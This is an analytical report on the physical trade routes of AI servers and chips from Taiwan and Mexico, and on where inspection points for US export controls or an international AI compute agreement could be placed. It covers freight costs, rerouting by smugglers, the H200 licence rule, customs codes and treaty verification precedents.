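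The exact size of the trade is less certain than its growth. Banamex counted $60.4 billion of servers going from Mexico to AI data centres in the United States in the first half of 2026, well below S&P's total, and *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* gives $46.9 billion for the first seven months. The sources presumably count different sets of products. Adding up different countries' exports can also count the same hardware twice. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025. Factories in Mexico probably complete or integrate many of these machines and send them to the United States, so they can appear as server exports from both Taiwan and Mexico. Port statistics similarly count containers more than once when they change ships.

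Nearly all of the Mexican servers appear to enter the United States in two places. At Laredo, in southern Texas, imports under heading 8471 rose from $6.06 billion in 2023 to $30.83 billion in 2025, according to Texas Border Business' *Port Laredo Slips to Third*. About 800 kilometres to the north-west, the crossings around El Paso and neighbouring Santa Teresa, New Mexico, received about $50 billion of computers and related products in 2025. An executive at the property firm CBRE confirmed this figure in KRWG's *Industrial trends and trade in the El Paso/Santa Teresa border region* (2026) and called the region the country's main entry point for such goods. Together the two areas received about $81 billion, close to the total expected if they handled almost everything Mexico sent. The product categories may not match exactly, but the split is plausible because El Paso's share is about 62%,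 and Kelly reports that the state of Chihuahua, just across the border, accounted for almost two-thirds of Mexico's exports under the heading in 2024.

Here too, the busiest crossing is not the one that receives the most servers. Laredo handled 46.0% of US–Mexico land trade in 2024, while El Paso and Santa Teresa together handled 20.0%, according to the Hunt Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas at El Paso. An official who ranked the crossings by total trade would send most of the inspectors to Laredo, although El Paso and Santa Teresa received more than 1.5 times as much in computers as Laredo did. This could change, because Foxconn's new plant in Guadalajara, far to the south, will probably send much of its output through Laredo.

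Servers have also raised the average value of a lorry's cargo. Loaded containers on lorries entering through the El Paso region were worth an average of $97,868 between January and November 2025, compared with $42,093 for the whole border, according to the Hunt Institute (2026). The institute reported in June that the region's average value per lorry reached $108,370 in the first three months of 2026. A lorry full of AI racks carries cargo worth far more than any of these averages. Fernando Alba, Chihuahua's deputy economy minister, told the Financial Times that one lorry of servers was the equivalent of a thousand cars.

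That comparison is realistic. Dimerco puts the price of a fully equipped rack at close to $4 million. Ten racks of two tonnes each would make a full lorry load worth about $40 million. If all of the $82.9 billion that Mexico exported in the first half of 2026 had been such racks, about 2,100 lorries could have carried them, or fewer than 12 a day. The real number must be considerably higher because the total includes cheaper machines, but the trade is still physically very small.

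### How much goes by air

*Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), uses customs data from 42 countries that consistently report how their goods travel. Air carried 0.8% of these countries' trade by weight but 29.5% by value. Sea carried 87.1% by weight and 44.4% by value. The rest went by road, rail and other or unknown means. These shares imply that an average kilogram of air cargo was worth about 72 times as much as an average kilogram of sea cargo.

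Aircraft carried 56% of the trade in servers by value, 68% of that in data storage units and more than 99% of that in memory chips. They carried 71.5%, by value, of all trade in goods that IATA classed as AI-related. These goods made up 53.5% of the value of all air trade in the sample but only 7% of its weight, so they were worth about 15 times as much per kilogram as other air cargo.

IATA has an interest in these results because it represents more than 370 airlines, and much of its report is about how important air cargo is to the economy. The customs data are probably sound, but the category of AI-related goods is so broad that it makes the link between airlines and AI look stronger than it is. World trade in these goods was $2.1 trillion in 2015 and $3.9 trillion in 2025. Hardly anyone was buying AI servers in 2015, so a large part of the category must be general electronics and their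 parts. Other researchers also define the category broadly. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) puts such goods at 23% of American imports, with Mexico and Taiwan accounting for about half of US trade in them. But only about half of the imports are computing hardware, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), and the rest includes electrical, networking and cooling equipment.

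The figure for servers is therefore more useful than the one for AI-related goods in general, but it also covers ordinary servers. The 42 countries represent only 37% of world trade, and IATA describes the results as indicative. The other 44% of servers includes those that went by road as well as those that went by sea. Mexico supplied more than a third of US server imports in the first half of 2026, and most of those machines presumably came by lorry.

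### What a kilogram of server is worth

Air freight is expensive, so whether shippers use it depends mainly on the cargo's value per kilogram. A rack that costs $4 million and weighs two tonnes is worth $2,000 a kilogram. Two tonnes is at the heavy end for a rack, and a lighter one at the same price would be worth more per kilogram.

For comparison, the average container that crossed the US–Mexico border by lorry in 2025 was worth $42,093, and we assume it held ten tonnes of goods. Xeneta, a freight analysis firm, put the average spot rate for air freight at $3.40 a kilogram in June 2026. Sending goods by sea instead of air might add 30 days to the journey, during which the owner's money is tied up in them. The last row of the table uses a rate of 10% a year for this cost.

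| | AI server rack | Average container load |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $4,000,000 | $42,093 |
| Weight | 2,000 kg | 10,000 kg |
| Value per kilogram | $2,000 | $4.21 |
| Air freight at $3.40 a kilogram | $6,800 | $34,000 |
| Air freight as a share of value | 0.17% | 81% |
| Cost of 30 days' delay at 10% a year | $32,900 | $346 |

Flying the ordinary load would cost $34,000 and save only $346, while flying the rack costs $6,800 and saves almost five times that cost, not counting any work the data centre could have done in those 30 days. These figures are rough because airlines charge extra for bulky goods, a crate adds weight, and rates on crowded routes from Taiwan may be well above the world average. But even at three times the rate, air freight would cost the rack's owner about $20,000, or 0.5% of the rack's price. Kathy Liu, a vice-president at Dimerco, told The STAT Trade Times that a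 two-day delay to the opening of a data centre can mean millions in lost opportunity.

Someone trying to avoid inspection could send a $4 million rack on an extra flight through another country for perhaps $7,000 to $20,000 more, which is too little to keep anyone on a particular route. If anything confines the hardware to a few places, it must be the location of the factories, the need for special handling or the law.

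### The airports

Taiwan is an island, so every server it exports leaves by air or sea. Data-processing machines made up 33.5% of its $574.3 billion of exports between January and August 2026, or about $192 billion (Chatterjee, 2026, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*). Chuang, in *Taiwan air cargo volume set to hit historic peak in 2026*, attributed the expected record in air cargo to AI servers and advanced chips, most of them going to the United States. Dimerco reported that AI and chip shipments had filled the Taipei air cargo hub to capacity in July.

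Taoyuan's exact share of Taiwan's server exports is hard to establish. If servers from Taiwan went by air as often as those in IATA's sample, and nearly all of those air shipments left through Taoyuan, the airport would handle a little over half of the exports by value. The true share is probably higher, because IATA's average includes cheaper machines, for which speed matters less, and countries that can send servers by road, which Taiwan cannot. Taoyuan may therefore be the most important single transport site for finished AI servers in Asia, but shippers can avoid it by sending servers by sea, as some probably do.

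Dimerco recently handled 320 server racks in a single job on a tight schedule, using the main decks of several Boeing 747 freighters. At $4 million per rack, the shipment would have been worth almost $1.3 billion. If each rack held 72 chips, it contained about 23,000. Inspectors enforcing a verification agreement with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need to detect every delivery of that size.

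Other airports matter at different steps of the journey. South Korea's airports are important for memory chips. Korean Air's cargo revenue rose 46% in the second quarter of 2026, driven by AI chips, server racks and data centre equipment. Japan Airlines has expanded its freighter services between Tokyo's Narita airport and Taipei, Bangkok and Hanoi. Freight at Singapore's Changi airport grew 8.7% in the first half of the year, and space on flights from Kuala Lumpur and Penang was scarce. In the United States, Chicago ranks second to the El Paso region for computer imports. The CBRE executive attributed this to air freight arriving at O'Hare. Los Angeles ranks third, and San Francisco is a hub where Dimerco holds equipment until a data centre is ready for it.

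A server can also wait in a warehouse between flights. Dimerco uses regional hubs in Singapore and San Francisco so that equipment arrives in the order builders need it. It also keeps stock in free trade zones and in bonded warehouses, where owners can store goods before paying duty. This lets a customer redirect equipment from one project to another without unnecessary charges. The service is a normal commercial one, but the destination on the first set of papers may not be the final one.

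Air routes are easier to change than the routes of large container ships. A container port may need years to deepen its berths and install cranes, whereas an airline can move a freighter to any airport that can handle it. Cathay Cargo said that it had rapidly moved capacity into South-East Asia as factories opened there, restoring freighter services and using upgraded passenger aircraft. China Airlines added freighter flights to the region for the same reason. The airports that are important now are therefore a good guide to where the factories are, but much less reliable for predicting where the servers will be in three years.

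### What still goes by sea

Much of what a data centre needs besides AI chips is too heavy or too cheap to send by air. Dimerco says that cabling and empty racks can travel by ocean, while AI chips, control systems and fully assembled racks go by air. Transformers and the chillers that cool the building are often so large that shippers treat them as special projects, and oversized equipment commonly goes by ship. Checks at a seaport may therefore reveal that someone is building a large data centre, but may not be a good way to count its chips.

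Ships also bring parts to the server factories. The trip from the docks at Los Angeles or Long Beach to Mexico takes under two days, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*. Parts that take this route pass through the United States on their way to Mexico and return inside a server. The most expensive chips probably fly most of the way, as memory does elsewhere, while bulky parts such as metal frames and cables can come by ship.

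Some complete servers also go by sea, but it is unclear how many. Los Angeles ranks high for computer imports, and the CBRE executive mentioned its two seaports when explaining why. But the city also has a major cargo airport, so the ranking does not show how the computers arrived. Imports through the Port of Los Angeles fell by $26 billion, or 8.8%, in 2025, with declines in toys, furniture and articles of iron and steel, while Mexico's server exports more than doubled. A port can lose a lot of trade during a boom in AI hardware because most of its trade is unrelated to AI.

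AI servers would barely show up in container statistics even if all of them went by ship. At $2,000 a kilogram, Taiwan's $192 billion of data-processing machines would weigh about 96,000 tonnes. At ten tonnes per container, they would fill 9,600 twenty-foot containers (TEU), less than half the capacity of the largest container ships. The world's ports handled roughly 100,000 times as many in 2025. Much of what Taiwan exports is worth less per kilogram than an AI rack, so the real weight is greater, but even ten times the weight would fit on four or five ships. Port rankings by TEU are therefore almost no help in working out where AI hardware goes.

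### Where the hardware is most concentrated

The supply chain is most concentrated at the factories that make and package the chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, and buyers who want the best ones have no alternative to it. Three companies make nearly all of the memory that goes beside the processors. No airport or border crossing handles a comparable share of the world's AI hardware, because finished servers leave from several countries. A shipper can also switch to another airport for a few thousand dollars.

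Server assembly is much less concentrated. About half a dozen Taiwanese firms do most of it, but they have factories in Taiwan, Mexico, South-East Asia and soon, if their plans go ahead, Texas. The transport sites with the highest shares of server traffic are next to these factory clusters. Taoyuan handles servers built in Taiwan, and El Paso handles those built in Ciudad Juárez. Both sites could lose much of this traffic if the assemblers moved, as Chinese factories did within a decade.

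Seaports rank last for finished AI servers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because IATA's sample leaves out most of world trade and does not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The value of the goods is separate evidence for the same conclusion, since the buyer of a $4 million rack has little reason to wait a month to save a few thousand dollars on freight.

Most of these figures describe lawful trade with the United States. The crossings at El Paso and Laredo would matter a great deal for an agreement that counted American imports of AI hardware. For enforcing American export controls, hardware sent to other countries matters more, but the data on it are much poorer. About 6% of Mexico's server exports went to countries other than the United States in the year to June 2026. The same share of exports in the first half of 2026 would be worth about $5 billion, enough to buy about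 1,250 racks with 90,000 AI chips. Even this small share could therefore include a very large amount of computing power, although some of the exports were certainly ordinary servers and there is no reason to suppose that the rest were unlawful.

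## Where an inspection point could be placed

Managers at the plants that make AI chips could count nearly all of them, but they rarely know who the final user will be. A data centre operator knows its customers but can show an inspector only its own machines. Inspections at most points in between would cover fewer chips than at the plants but reveal more about the buyer. The right choice also depends on whether an authority wants to stop unlawful sales or keep a count of chips.

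### Six places along the route

The entries in this table are rough judgements based on how the trade works, not measurements.

| Place | Coverage | Cost of going round it | What officials can learn there about the final user | Who controls the site | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory or packaging plant | Nearly all new advanced chips | Very high | Little: the plant's customer is the chip's designer | TSMC and, mostly, Taiwan | Low if inspectors use production records |
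| Server assembler's gate | Most new servers, if every factory takes part | Moderate | The first buyer, who may be a distributor | The assembler and the host country | Low |
| Airport or seaport of export | High near a factory cluster, partial worldwide | A few thousand dollars per rack | The recipient named on the papers | The exporting country's customs service | High if the cargo misses its flight |
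| Transit hub | Unknown | Very low | The old recipient and the new one, if the papers change | The hub's customs service, with lighter rules in free trade zones | Moderate |
| Border of the destination | High for lawful imports | High for large firms, lower for smugglers | The importer | The destination country | Moderate |
| Receiving data centre | Every declared site, no undeclared ones | Low for anyone with a hidden site | The operator and perhaps its customers | The operator and the host country | Low |

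The first place on the list is the chip factory, which nobody can bypass without building another TSMC, but chips leave it long before they are sold to a user. Officials can still check there whether the company ordering the chips is a front for a barred one, and American rules already use the factory in this way. Chipmakers and packaging firms that work for an unapproved designer must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrows how they can show otherwise.

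Inspectors would first see finished servers at the assembler's gate. The assembler has already tested each machine and listed its serial number, so inspectors could do much of their work before the server left the factory. But what the assembler knows about the buyer depends on how the sale was made. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe three routes. Some users buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through distributors, who usually sell to resellers. There are only a few large distributors but many small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the machines unless they knew that it planned to divert them. They are not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, but once a sale looks ordinary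 they have little reason to track the server further.

At an airport, customs officers have clear legal powers and papers that name a recipient, but they have less time. At an interest rate of 10% a year, each day of delay costs the owner of a $4 million rack about $1,100. For a shipment of 320 racks, like the one Dimerco handled, that is about $350,000 a day, excluding the cost of holding the aircraft and leaving the data centre unfinished. An inspection at the factory gate that overlapped with testing would avoid most of this cost.

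Transit hubs are the easiest places to avoid, but officers there can compare a crate's arrival and departure papers. If the departure papers name a new recipient in another country, officers have good reason to ask questions. For hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia, the November rule's licence requirement moves the check to before the chips leave the exporter. Exporters must report even the sales to American companies that the rule exempts from licensing.

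The last two places give the best information about the user, but the authority may not have access to them. China has no reason to enforce American export controls at its own border. Data centres are easier to inspect in friendly countries. Avellar and Grunewald rate data centre visits as highly effective but costly, and they give checks of export documents a low rating.

Staffing is a constraint at every site. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even that to close the agency's resource gap. They suggest that companies or accredited private auditors do much of the checking. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting these auditors, but such a system would suit assembler gates, where a few large firms could pay for permanent staff.

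### How rerouting changes the comparison

A set of inspection points can cover a smaller share of servers than the sum of their separate shares, because a server that passes through several of them counts only once. If 60% of servers leave through monitored gates, 50% go through monitored airports and 40% do both, the gates and airports together cover 70%.

The share of illicit goods that inspectors catch is then:

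share caught = coverage × chance of inspection × chance of recognition

All three terms in the formula refer to illicit shipments. An airport that handles half of all lawful server exports might handle only a tenth of the smuggled ones. The formula also counts only one chance of inspection per shipment, so it slightly understates the result when servers pass through several inspection points.

The next table compares placing inspectors at three large airports with placing them at the gates of every server assembler. The shares caught follow from the other percentages, which are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

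| | Three large airports | All assembler gates |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before smugglers reroute | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of recognition | 50% | 30% |
| **Share caught before rerouting** | **6%** | **5.4%** |
| Coverage after smugglers reroute | 15% | 75% |
| **Share caught after rerouting** | **1.5%** | **4.5%** |

The example assumes that smuggled shipments are harder to recognize at the gates because the papers there may name only the first buyer. Coverage at the gates starts below 100% because some smugglers deal in loose chips or second-hand servers, and it falls as more of them do. At the airports, three quarters of the smugglers switch to another airport or a ship.

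If smugglers move 100,000 chips a year, inspections at the airports catch 6,000 at first and inspections at the gates catch 5,400. An official who looked only at the first year's results would choose the airports. Once the smugglers have adapted, the airport inspections catch 1,500 and the gate inspections catch 4,500. The airports could match the gates only if they kept at least 45% coverage, which means that no more than one in four of the smugglers who used them could stop doing so. Inspecting every server at the airports would raise the number caught there to 7,500 if no more smugglers left, but smugglers have a much stronger reason to leave when inspection is certain than when the chance is one in five.

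The result also depends heavily on whether inspectors can recognise servers that will be diverted. Many servers may leave the factory in an honest sale before a reseller decides, months later, to divert them, and no inspector at the gate could recognise those. If this lowered the chance of recognition to 10%, the gates would catch 1.5% after rerouting, the same as the airports. The case for using gates to enforce export controls is therefore weaker than their coverage suggests, unless inspectors can use the serial numbers they record there to trace a server that turns up elsewhere.

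Under an international agreement, inspectors would record every server and would not need to guess what the buyer intends. They could check every shipment at an inspection point and recognize nearly all the servers, so the main limit would be the share of servers that pass through one. Inspection points that cover 75% of servers would still miss far too many for an agreement with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would also need a count at the chip factory.

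Real smugglers may not reroute as readily as in the example, but they can afford to. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, according to one person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That was about three times the price a year earlier, a rise of around $600,000. An extra flight for a whole rack costs perhaps $7,000 to $20,000, and an eight-chip server is much lighter than a rack. The price comes from one person, and not all of the rise is profit, but the detour would cost little by comparison even if the smugglers' gain were only a tenth of the rise.

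The United States extended its controls to more countries in 2023 and again in November 2026 because of diversion. These additions are weaker evidence that routes have moved. Smugglers may have moved to countries that were not yet listed, but officials may also have learned more about routes that already existed.

### The inspection point that the H200 rule created

An authority can also require by law that goods take a particular route. The United States did this in January 2026 for H200-class chips going to China. The chips could physically take many routes, but BIS would consider licence applications favourably for only one.

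The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, about a third more than an H100's, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits. BIS reviews applications to send such chips to China or Macau case by case if they ship from the United States, but still presumes that it will refuse if they ship from any other country.

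TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the direct route to China would be a short flight. But the chips must enter the United States first to qualify for the easier review. A presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips when they do not help build up the American technology supply chain. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that foreign-made chips would therefore presumably incur the tariff when they arrived for testing. The tariff is nearly 150 times the air freight on an AI rack, so it costs much more than the detour.

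Before the chips leave again, an independent laboratory in the United States must review every shipment, though it may test a representative sample from a batch rather than every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and may not own a stake in any party to the sale. The exporter chooses the laboratory, pays its fees and files its certificate with BIS. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, which is an important safeguard against exporters choosing a lenient one.

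The laboratory checks that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips are no higher than the licence application stated. This prevents an exporter from getting a licence for an H200 and shipping a faster chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), described the purpose as verifying "performance and security", but the rule lists only technical capabilities for the laboratory to confirm.

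Testing a chip in America doesn't show where it goes afterwards. The rule deals with the final user through paperwork. The exporter must describe the physical security at the receiving site and how the recipient will screen customers who use the chips remotely. It must also list certain remote users, including those in China, and confirm that the chips are not for military use. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these statements. None of the rule's certifications requires anyone to count the chips after delivery, although BIS can attach conditions to individual licences. The rule also doesn't require the laboratory to record serial numbers, which would be cheap and would help investigators later.

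The total performance of a product shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Lawful trade with China is unusually easy to supervise because BIS can use sales records and export filings to check compliance with this limit, and it expected the rule to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year.

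Very little of this trade took place at first, mainly because of decisions in Beijing. In January, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions, according to Covington. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in mid-July Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

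Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The company also left sales of these products to China out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

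Far fewer chips seem to have reached the mainland than were waiting to enter. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by early November, while about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The storage figure comes from two unnamed Reuters sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If all 600,000 chips had been part of the $2.4 billion, they would have cost $4,000 each. A year earlier, when servers were much cheaper, an eight-chip H200 server sold in mainland China for roughly $300,000, or more than $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. The stockpile may include chips that Nvidia or its partners had not yet sold or that came from elsewhere, or the estimate may be wrong. BIS should be able to find out how many went through the lawful route, because exporters must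 file the laboratory certificates before shipment.

American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any licensed chips stored there had already passed the American inspection point. Beijing stopped them at a second inspection point, the border between Hong Kong and the mainland. This shows that a destination's own border can be effective when its government wants to keep goods out and the importers are large companies that need its goodwill. However, three people told Reuters that small quantities had still got through via intermediaries and indirect routes.

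The January rule covers nearly all lawful exports to China, because a company that wants a licence has to use the American route. It does not constrain a smuggler who buys servers in South-East Asia and never applies for a licence. The tariff may even help the smuggler a little by raising the price of lawful chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more broadly that export controls depend on somebody being able to verify the final user and detect diversion through other countries, but do not provide the means to do either.

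### Custody records, factory inspections and customs data

Researchers who design international agreements usually start at the factory and try to keep track of each chip from there. Under the obligations in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), for example, every AI chip suitable for a data centre would have a unique identifier, and governments would report where their chips were. Each chip would have to be in a factory, data centre, storage site or destruction site, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors could then treat a late delivery as a possible violation without first finding the missing chips.

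*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes into more detail about transport. Governments would give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own country. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving countries would agree on the route, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body, which could also require custody records. Broken chips would count as working ones until the body had certified their destruction, so nobody could report a working chip as broken and keep using it. Leaving a finished $4 million rack idle for the full 14 days would cost about $15,000 in interest. A manufacturer could avoid most of that by giving notice while still building the rack.

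These records need checking, but checking a sample of the chips may be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors verify the location and owner of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to detect large undeclared clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds an incentive for companies by making the last recorded holder responsible if a chip disappears. Server builders, which now have little reason to worry about resellers that look honest, would then have more. The proposal relies on random audits because training a leading AI system takes so many chips that a sample would probably include some of the missing ones. This argument weakens if fewer chips are needed to break the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that diverting chips during transport would then become easier, but finds no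 particular size at which tracking stops working.

Forgery is a more immediate problem. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks would work mainly against people of low to moderate skill, since more skilled people can forge papers or hide behind obscure company structures. They also doubt that American officials could trace chips through foreign companies' records without formal cooperation from other governments. An agreement would provide that cooperation, but the forger might then be a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes opponents with the resources of a major state, so it proposes physical inspections and cameras as well as records.

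Factory inspection would give the records a reliable starting point. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, companies fabricate the most advanced AI chips in fewer than 20 facilities. Inspectors there could install cameras and interview employees. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits onto wafers. If the plant declared much less than it could make, inspectors would have grounds to investigate. They could also check sample chips partway through production for any agreed security features.

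*How to Catch a GPU* considers it infeasible at present for a government to evade these checks by hiding a factory that makes leading AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. It proposes halting production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. Of the eight plans for international agreements it reviews, six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips, the task closest to inspecting shipments.

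Even perfect records of new chips would leave out the ones already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying an owner, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. One per cent of this last group would be more than 33,000 chips. Governments would have to declare their existing chips when they joined, and inspectors would have no factory records to check many of those declarations against. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that lost or stolen chips are likely to be hard to find because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance.

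Analysts could use customs data to check a country's declarations of its data centres without visiting a site. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for a sudden rise in the country's imports of AI hardware that its declared data centres do not explain. They say another country can use this method without the suspected country's permission, but that the suspected country could evade it by making its own chips or using older ones.

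Another limitation is that sources disagree on the total for Mexico's server exports. S&P's and Banamex's figures for trade with the United States in the first half of 2026 differ by about $17.4 billion, enough to buy about 4,350 racks with more than 300,000 AI chips. An analyst would have to resolve such differences before accusing anyone of breaking an agreement. Customs data are therefore more useful for noticing a sudden change than for keeping an exact total.

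### Whether rival states would accept inspectors

Rival countries have allowed each other's inspectors at their factories before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Both sides checked departing vehicles that were large enough to hold a banned missile. Wasil and colleagues point to several other precedents, including New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia that allowed 18 inspections a year, and the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which can inspect a suspicious site at short notice.

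Such access can also disappear, as it did for American customs officers in Shanghai and Shenzhen. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that governments may find inspections intrusive and that many of the methods depend on permission from the country under suspicion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also predicts that the access requirements will be politically difficult. It assumes strong political will, so its conclusion that verification is feasible is not evidence that governments would agree to it.

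Inspectors at the gate of an AI server factory, like those at the Votkinsk missile plant, could count what comes out without learning how the factory works or what the buyer will do with the product. They would see fewer secrets there than inside a chip plant or a data centre. But the inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, while an employee could carry an AI chip out of a server factory in a bag. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the number of chips entering the factory with the number leaving in servers, returned as faulty or still in stock. To do this, they would need the factory's internal records, which a company may be less willing to share.

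Another difficulty is that the most important factories are in Taiwan. Under the missile treaty, each side let the other inspect a plant on its own territory. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need inspectors at plants that belong to neither, in a place that Beijing claims. Taiwan's government would have to consent, and it might refuse to admit Chinese officials, or demand a role in the agreement that Beijing would reject. Inspectors from an international body or neutral countries might be more acceptable, though Washington and Beijing would still have to trust their reports.

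Governments could start more modestly by exchanging records they already hold. Washington has export filings for the H200s that entered mainland China lawfully, and Beijing has import approvals. If both sets of records included serial numbers, officials could match them and investigate discrepancies without crossing a border. The exchange would reveal nothing about smuggled chips, and either government could omit entries, but it would show whether the two can keep consistent records of the trade they both permit.

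Inspectors would have to check China's own chips inside China. Beijing has restricted H200 imports partly to reduce dependence on American technology, and it wants companies to run AI models on Chinese processors. The more of these processors China makes, the smaller the share of its computing power that inspectors could count at TSMC, an assembler's factory or any border.

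## Which shipments to open, and how many

Officials at an inspection point can usually open only a small part of the cargo that passes, and they choose what to open mainly by what the exporter has declared. For AI servers, the declaration is a poor guide even when the exporter is honest.

### What a declaration shows

A customs declaration gives the sender, the recipient, the value, the weight and the HS code of the goods. Countries share the first six digits of the code and can add more digits of their own. No six-digit code covers AI servers alone. At the US Federal Reserve Board, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, looked for the codes that come closest and settled on three:

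| Code | Official description, shortened | AI hardware it covers | Ordinary goods it also covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete Nvidia DGX servers | Desktop computers sold without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Boards that carry the AI chips in a server | Adapter cards |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories | Graphics cards and server parts | Cases and circuit boards for office computers |

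The United States also has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips. Imports recorded under it are far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think this is because many of the processors cross the border inside servers or on graphics cards. Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* also reports that most of the processors from Taiwan are already in computers when they leave. An officer who looked for AI chips under the code for graphics processors would miss most of them.

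Two governments can record the same trade under different codes. The table compares American and Taiwanese records of Taiwan's exports to the United States in 2025, in billions of dollars. The monthly figures come from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*.

| Code | July, US records | July, Taiwan's records | January–July, US records | January–July, Taiwan's records |
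|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 8.94 | 3.86 | 27.57 | 19.12 |
| 8471.80 | 1.02 | 4.63 | 8.82 | 32.72 |
| 8473.30 | 2.96 | 4.79 | 23.02 | 9.64 |
| Total | 12.92 | 13.28 | 59.41 | 61.48 |

The totals for the seven months differ by about 3.5%, but Taiwan recorded 3.7 times as much as the United States under 8471.80. Exporters and importers are probably describing the same boards and servers differently. A trader could reasonably declare a board with eight AI chips as a processing unit, some other unit or a part. Smuggling is an unlikely explanation, because most of this trade is lawful and the totals nearly match.

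A computer system that selected cargo by code and flagged only 8471.50 would have picked up 69% of July's three-code total from American records and 29% from Taiwanese ones. Flagging all three codes would pick up the rest, but also many more ordinary computers and parts. A country could add its own digits to the codes for AI servers, which would help when exporters declare their goods honestly.

Dishonest exporters can choose a description that draws less attention. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized AI servers that the exporter had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, they seized another shipment declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

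### Comparing two countries' records

A false declaration in one country may show up as a mismatch with another country's trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, Juniewicz used mirror statistics, which compare two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

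The missing $3.2 billion would correspond to about 94,000 AI chips if all of it consisted of AI servers. This estimate assumes a price of about $34,000 a chip, based on imports by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

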